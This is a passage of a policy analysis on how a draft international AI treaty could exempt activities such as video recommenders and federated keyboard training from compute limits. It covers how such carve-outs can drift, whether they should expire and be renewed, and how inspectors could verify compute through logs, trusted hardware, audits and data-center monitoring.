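Suppose the agency grants an exemption for "video recommendation." In the first year, the company trains a model from scratch on records of what people watched. In the second, engineers add transcripts to its inputs, which helps it recommend videos that nobody has clicked on yet. In the third, they rebuild it on a pre-trained language model, as *PLUM* describes. By the fourth, users can ask it questions in ordinary language, and it searches the web to answer them.

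Every version recommends videos, so the label stays accurate. But the agency assessed a model that could only rank a list, and it is now exempting one that can write and use tools. No single step looks like a violation, and the engineers may have had good commercial reasons for all of them. A carve-out for "code completion" could expand in the same way, from something like Cursor's Tab, which suggests the next edit, to something like Composer, which edits files and runs commands on its own.

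The compute used for training under an exempt label can also grow. If it grew fourfold a year, as it has for Meta's advertising model, a run of 10²³ FLOP would reach 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three years, well above the threshold for the draft's general ban.

The carve-out would prevent much of this if it described how the company builds the model and what the model does, instead of naming a product. It could cover, for instance, models that start from random weights, learn only from records of user actions and output only scores for items on a list. The company in the example would then lose the exemption in its second year, when it added transcripts, whatever it called the product. A limit on computing would deal with growth.

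Under this wording, a strict definition would treat transcripts like a change of purpose, even though they probably make the recommender slightly better without making it dangerous. Engineers would then have to consult a lawyer about ordinary improvements. The agency could reduce this burden by approving a list of small changes in advance, as Article IV already does for monitored training runs.

### A standing exemption or a renewable license

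Article IV(4) sets no expiry date for carve-outs, so they appear to stand until someone ends them. This would let companies plan years ahead and let the agency spend its time on riskier activities.

A standing carve-out could be hard to withdraw. Because each Executive Council member can veto the agency's decisions, the government whose company benefits could presumably veto the withdrawal. The carve-out can be granted only if neither government objects, but either one could then keep it in place. It is unclear whether the Director-General's emergency powers would help. They cover the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research, and the text doesn't mention carve-outs. The agency could still order a pause, but only if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities.

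If the license has a fixed term, the exemption lapses by default when the term ends, unless the agency renews it and neither government objects. The company has to explain what has changed, so the agency doesn't have to discover it by itself.

The right term depends on how fast the activity changes. If computing grows fourfold a year, as it did at Meta, and better algorithms are worth another factor of three, effective training grows by:

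growth = 12^years

That growth multiplies effective training by about 1.9 over 90 days, 12 over one year, and 144 over two years. Both rates might be too high for a mature recommender, and the threefold figure comes from research on language models. But even at half the yearly growth, or sixfold a year, a four-year license would permit a model with 1,296 times the effective training of the one the agency examined.

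A one-year exemption seems a reasonable compromise for the largest systems. Between renewals, the company could file a short statement every 90 days, on the same schedule as the chip registers under Article V. The statement would list the starting weights, the number of parameters, the computing used since the last statement and the kinds of output the model can produce. If any of these passed a limit in the license, the agency would review the exemption early.

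Harmless activities can lose their protection when exemptions have to be renewed. The American Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids people to break digital locks, but the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions that last three years. One let people unlock their phones for use on another network. In 2012 the Librarian declined to extend it to newly bought phones, and Congress restored it in 2014. The Copyright Office has since adopted a shorter procedure for renewing exemptions that nobody meaningfully opposes.

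An AI treaty would need a similar shortcut, because either superpower could otherwise threaten a rival's advertising industry every year by objecting to license renewals. The agency could renew a license automatically if the company's statements stayed within the license's limits, and accept a government's objection only if it identified a change in the model. If the license lapsed, the company should still be able to run the last approved version while the dispute continued. Its recommendations would become stale, probably within days, but the service would stay online.

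## Checking that an exempt activity is what it claims to be

A company could lie in the statements it files every 90 days, and the draft agreement gives inspectors few ways to find out. The agency normally receives no code, data or model from the developer of an exempt run, so it has to use other evidence to check whether the run is as small as the developer believes or claims.

### Four facts an inspector needs

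An exemption can depend on how many parameters a model has, how much computing has gone into it, which weights are updated, and where the training data come from.

A model file reveals the number of parameters but not the total computing.

An inspector who knows which weights receive the updates can tell whether a company is training a billion private copies or one shared model, and whether a recommender started from random numbers or as a language model. Hashes help the inspector identify those weights. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash. If a company reports a hash for every version it sends to phones, and an inspector finds a version whose hash matches none of the reported ones, the company has released an unreported update.

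The source of the data matters because an exemption for learning from people's typing shouldn't cover a company that trains its model on ten billion words from a frontier chatbot.

Under a rule based on FLOP alone, the inspector just has to establish the total compute used, but an exemption for "keyboards" may require establishing all four facts, which makes it much harder to enforce.

### Where privacy gets in the way

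Secure aggregation and differential privacy both hide what any one person contributed, so an inspector can't pick out one contribution and check that it came from somebody's typing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that "perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension."

These techniques can also hide fake participants. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which a server's operator simulates many phones that all report zero, so that the total reveals the one real person's data. Someone violating a treaty could instead use a rack of servers to simulate 6,500 phones and feed any text into a supposedly exempt run, and the masked updates would look the same as those from real phones.

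The conflict is narrower than it first appears, though, because an inspector who only has to limit the total computing used for training doesn't need to read anyone's messages. The amount of computing depends on the number of tokens, not their content.

### What the merging step reveals

The server that merges the updates knows the model's dimensions, the number of rounds and the number of phones in each. With a limit on each phone's text, these figures give a ceiling:

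total FLOP ≤ 6 × parameters × tokens per phone × phones per round × rounds

Google's largest keyboard model from 2023 has 6.4 million parameters. Training it for 3,000 rounds, with 6,500 phones per round and at most 24,000 tokens per phone each round (the limit in one of Google's 2024 tests), would use at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is about 1/560 of the reporting threshold.

This depends on the token limit being genuine. Without it, the inspector has to fall back on how fast phones can compute. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, report that a run of this length on Google's older system took 38 days. If 6,500 phones had trained without a break at the iPhone 17 Pro's sustained speed of 1.5 trillion operations a second, they would have performed:

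6,500 × 1.5 trillion × 38 × 86,400 ≈ 3.2 × 10²² FLOP

That is three times the reporting threshold. Phones train only for short periods, so the true figure is far lower, but an inspector can't prove this just by counting phones. The inspector also needs the instructions that the server sends to the phones.

Volunteers could collect those instructions without revealing anything they type. If a company secretly sent much heavier work to 1 percent of the participating phones, the chance that none of 300 randomly chosen participants would receive it is 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5 percent. In the 38-day run, only 24 percent of the available phones contributed, so the agency would need about 1,250 volunteers to get 300 participants. It would also have to keep the company from recognizing them. A company that targeted only a handful of phones would probably escape detection, but it would gain very little computing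 power.

### Google's move to protected servers

Daly and colleagues describe a new system that Google already uses to train keyboard models. It relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs), which protect data and can prove which program they are running. Training works like this:

1. A phone prepares a small set of training examples and requests an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in a group of TEEs.
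2. The phone checks a public log for two entries. One identifies the key service's software, and the other is an access policy that lists the programs allowed to process the data.
3. The phone encrypts its examples, attaches the policy and uploads them.
4. Google's servers start the training program in a TEE. The key service releases the decryption keys only if the program and the software running it match the policy.
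5. The program trains the model, adds noise for differential privacy and releases the result. Google can't read the examples at any stage, provided that the TEEs work as intended.

The log is append-only, so its operator can't alter or remove entries without leaving evidence. Eichner and colleagues say that Google uses Rekor, a log run by an independent non-profit. Anyone can read the training program, because the access policy contains its full text.

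In a live test on English-language keyboards, Google trained a model in three weeks, compared with two months for the model it was already using. The new model's privacy budget was 0.215, about a third of the old model's 0.641. A lower budget means stronger privacy because it limits how much the finished model can depend on any one person. With 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed about as fast and corrected about as many suggestions with either model.

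Better scheduling explains much of the privacy gain. The older system had to use whichever phones were available. The new one collects all the data first and can spread each person's contributions as far apart as possible. In a 5,000-round comparison, the most frequent participant contributed three times under the new system and eight under the old, and the minimum gap between contributions rose from 561 rounds to 1,822.

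The new system also reaches more people. It collected 17.8 million uploads for a Japanese model in about six days, while the older system used data from 8.5 million phones in 38 days. These are Google's own results, and its engineers tried only one configuration per model, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction.

### Training that has left the phone

Google's new system for its keyboard does the training on as few as 14 server machines instead of on users' phones. A treaty that exempted only "on-device" training would therefore not cover it, and would give Google a reason to return to the older method, which protects users less well.

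Exempting "federated learning" instead would cover the new system, since Google now defines the term by privacy principles rather than by where the computing happens. But a phone's memory and battery would then no longer limit the size of exempt models. Google has so far used the system for models with up to 10 million parameters, and Daly and colleagues expect much larger ones may need graphics processors. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) suggests extending the approach to large language models. A related Google system, described in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025), already runs language models in TEEs to summarize data from users' devices, although it doesn't train them.

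An exemption could cover training on users' data wherever it happens, as long as the total stays below a FLOP limit. Google's keyboard would qualify. Even with 10 million parameters, 5,000 rounds, 6,500 contributions per round and 24,000 tokens per contribution, a run would use at most 4.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 210 times less than the reporting threshold. Inspectors could also examine 14 servers more easily than millions of phones.

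### A public log as treaty evidence

Google's log would be useful for a treaty because it lets outsiders check a program without seeing the data. Inspectors in any country could read the same entries as privacy researchers. But Google built the system to prove privacy, and it has several gaps for an inspector trying to establish the size of a training run.

A published program doesn't have to contain the model it trains, because operators can load files while it runs, and those files don't appear in the log. Eichner and colleagues give model architecture as an example of something a company may want to keep secret. The privacy guarantee can still hold, because the noise protects each person whatever the model looks like. But an inspector might see only a program that trains "the model in this file", which could have 6 million weights or 6 billion. A loaded file could also contain starting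 weights from a language model, or extra training text.

Under a treaty, the log would have to include the number of parameters and hashes of the starting weights and every loaded file. The company could still keep the files private, but it couldn't replace them unnoticed. Inspectors would need to examine the files used in the largest runs.

The system also doesn't measure how much computation training uses. Adding that check to the program would be fairly easy, because Google's sample policy already sets a maximum privacy budget of 0.58 and stops the program if the calculated figure is higher. A treaty could require a few more lines of code that calculate 6ND after each round and stop at a FLOP limit. The key service already keeps records between runs to prevent an operator from repeating old rounds, so it could also store a running total for each model. But the total would miss any further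 training the company did on ordinary servers after the finished model left the TEE.

Fake phones also remain a problem. Google's design protects a real person even if every other participant is fake, but it doesn't prove that the others are real. An inspector could use the log to confirm how a program treated its data and still not know who wrote that data.

### When the operator owns the hardware

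All of this evidence depends on the TEEs being secure. Eichner and colleagues exclude three kinds of attack from the system's guarantees: physical access to the hardware, flaws in the processor, and side channels, which reveal secrets through things like timing or memory use. These attacks are a more serious concern for a treaty, because the suspected violator may be a government that owns the building and employs chip specialists.

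*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classifies trusted execution environments (TEEs) as needing further research before they can be used to prove what large AI training runs do. It lists repeated attacks on Intel's SGX, an earlier type of TEE, and reports that protected computing on graphics processors did not yet support jobs spread across several of them. A run large enough to worry a treaty agency would need that support, while the keyboard's small models don't, so TEEs are most mature for the runs that need the least inspection.

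The same review argues that hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency works this way. According to a statement quoted by Scher and colleagues, it has more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities and over 1,400 surveillance cameras. Inspectors could similarly seal the servers that run exempt training and check the seals on later visits.

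An operator might also restart a TEE from an old saved state or run two copies of it. Each copy could stay below a FLOP limit while the two together exceeded it. Google's key service guards against this by keeping the latest state in several TEEs. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) argues that such systems need a lot of trusted code, which is hard to verify. It proposes having randomly chosen phones audit the server in every round. As a simplified example, if a cheating company controlled 1 percent of the phones and four random auditors all had to approve, it would succeed on average once in 100 million attempts.

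That protection is weaker when the company under audit wrote the software on all the phones, so a treaty would need auditors who use software from someone other than that company. Eichner and colleagues note that phones could refuse to upload data unless an independent auditor had also signed the program. Google's production system did not use this option. The treaty agency could be that auditor for large runs, but requiring its signature for every keyboard update would let a foreign agency delay ordinary software for little benefit.

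### Training that never enters the log

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) points out that a log's guarantees apply only to what it contains, so the surrounding system has to ensure that every relevant event is logged. Some logs also need independent witnesses, or readers who compare their copies, to catch an operator who shows different histories to different people. For a treaty, missing entries are the larger problem, because a company could log the training of its keyboard model while training a prohibited model on other servers without logging it.

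Scher and Thiergart describe a way to narrow this gap, called compute accounting. A data center records what each chip did, inspectors confirm the records, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation. Entries in a public log could account for some of the chip-hours.

The records have to be nearly complete. Suppose a data center has 1,000 H100s, and inspectors can account for 23,500 of the 24,000 chip-hours in a day, or 98 percent. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the missing 500 hours are enough for about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. A hidden run using those hours every day could pass the reporting threshold in six days and the 10²⁴ FLOP ban in about a year and a half.

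### Cheaper checks

The simplest option is for companies to declare their exempt runs and for the agency to audit a few of the companies. If the agency audits one company in ten each year and always detects a lie, a company that lies for five years has a 41 percent chance of getting caught. Whistleblowers would raise that chance, and Article X of the draft agreement protects them from retaliation and cancels any secrecy contract that would silence them.

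Article X also allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours and up to 20 inspections per country each year. But the United States and China must both agree to each inspection, so either could protect its own companies by refusing. An audit program for exempt runs would need a rule that prevents either government from blocking an audit.

Inspecting the coordinating servers would provide better evidence without inspecting anyone's phone. Inspectors could read the code, count the rounds and confirm the model's size. They could also repeat part of the training to check the declared amount of computation, a method that Scher and Thiergart discuss for data centers. Privacy protections make this harder. Google's system prevents operators from repeating an analysis with fresh noise, because averaging the results would reveal more about individuals. The encryption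 keys also expire, after 30 days in one of Google's examples, so an inspector who arrives later can't decrypt the original data. Inspectors could instead use made-up text of the same length, which requires the same amount of computation.

Monitoring large data centers rather than phones would be the least intrusive option for everyone except the companies involved, for whom it would be the most intrusive. Under Article VII, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and check declared workloads. Software can already help identify AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart prefer limiting the capacity of connections between groups of chips, so that the chips could still send text to users but couldn't efficiently train a model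 together.

| Check | Intrusion | Cost | Violation it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations with audits | Low: company records | Low | A run of any size that the company omits and no audit finds |
| Inspecting coordinating servers | Moderate: code and server records, but no personal text | Moderate | A run of any size on other servers |
| Monitoring large data centers | High for operators, none for phone owners | High, but the treaty needs it anyway | About 5 × 10²³ FLOP a year on 16 unmonitored H100s, or 3 × 10²⁴ on a hidden cluster of 100 |
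| Public log with TEEs | Low for users, but companies must publish code | High to build, low per run | A run of any size outside the system |

Only data-center monitoring limits how large a missed violation could be, and that limit depends on finding the clusters. The other checks can show that a declared keyboard run is harmless, but not that the company is doing no other training. A treaty should therefore fund data-center monitoring first and use declarations for exempt runs.

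These checks would still not cover phones. A million iPhones training for three hours at the speed measured earlier could perform 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, enough to pass the reporting threshold in one night. But each phone's small memory would limit the size of the model, and owners would notice the heat and battery use. Checking volunteers' phones is a more proportionate safeguard than inspecting other people's private devices.

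The agency could reserve server inspections for runs whose declared ceiling is within a factor of ten of the reporting threshold. That would include the federated adapter for a 3-billion-parameter model, which was only a factor of 7 below the threshold at 4,000 tokens per phone, but not Google's keyboard.
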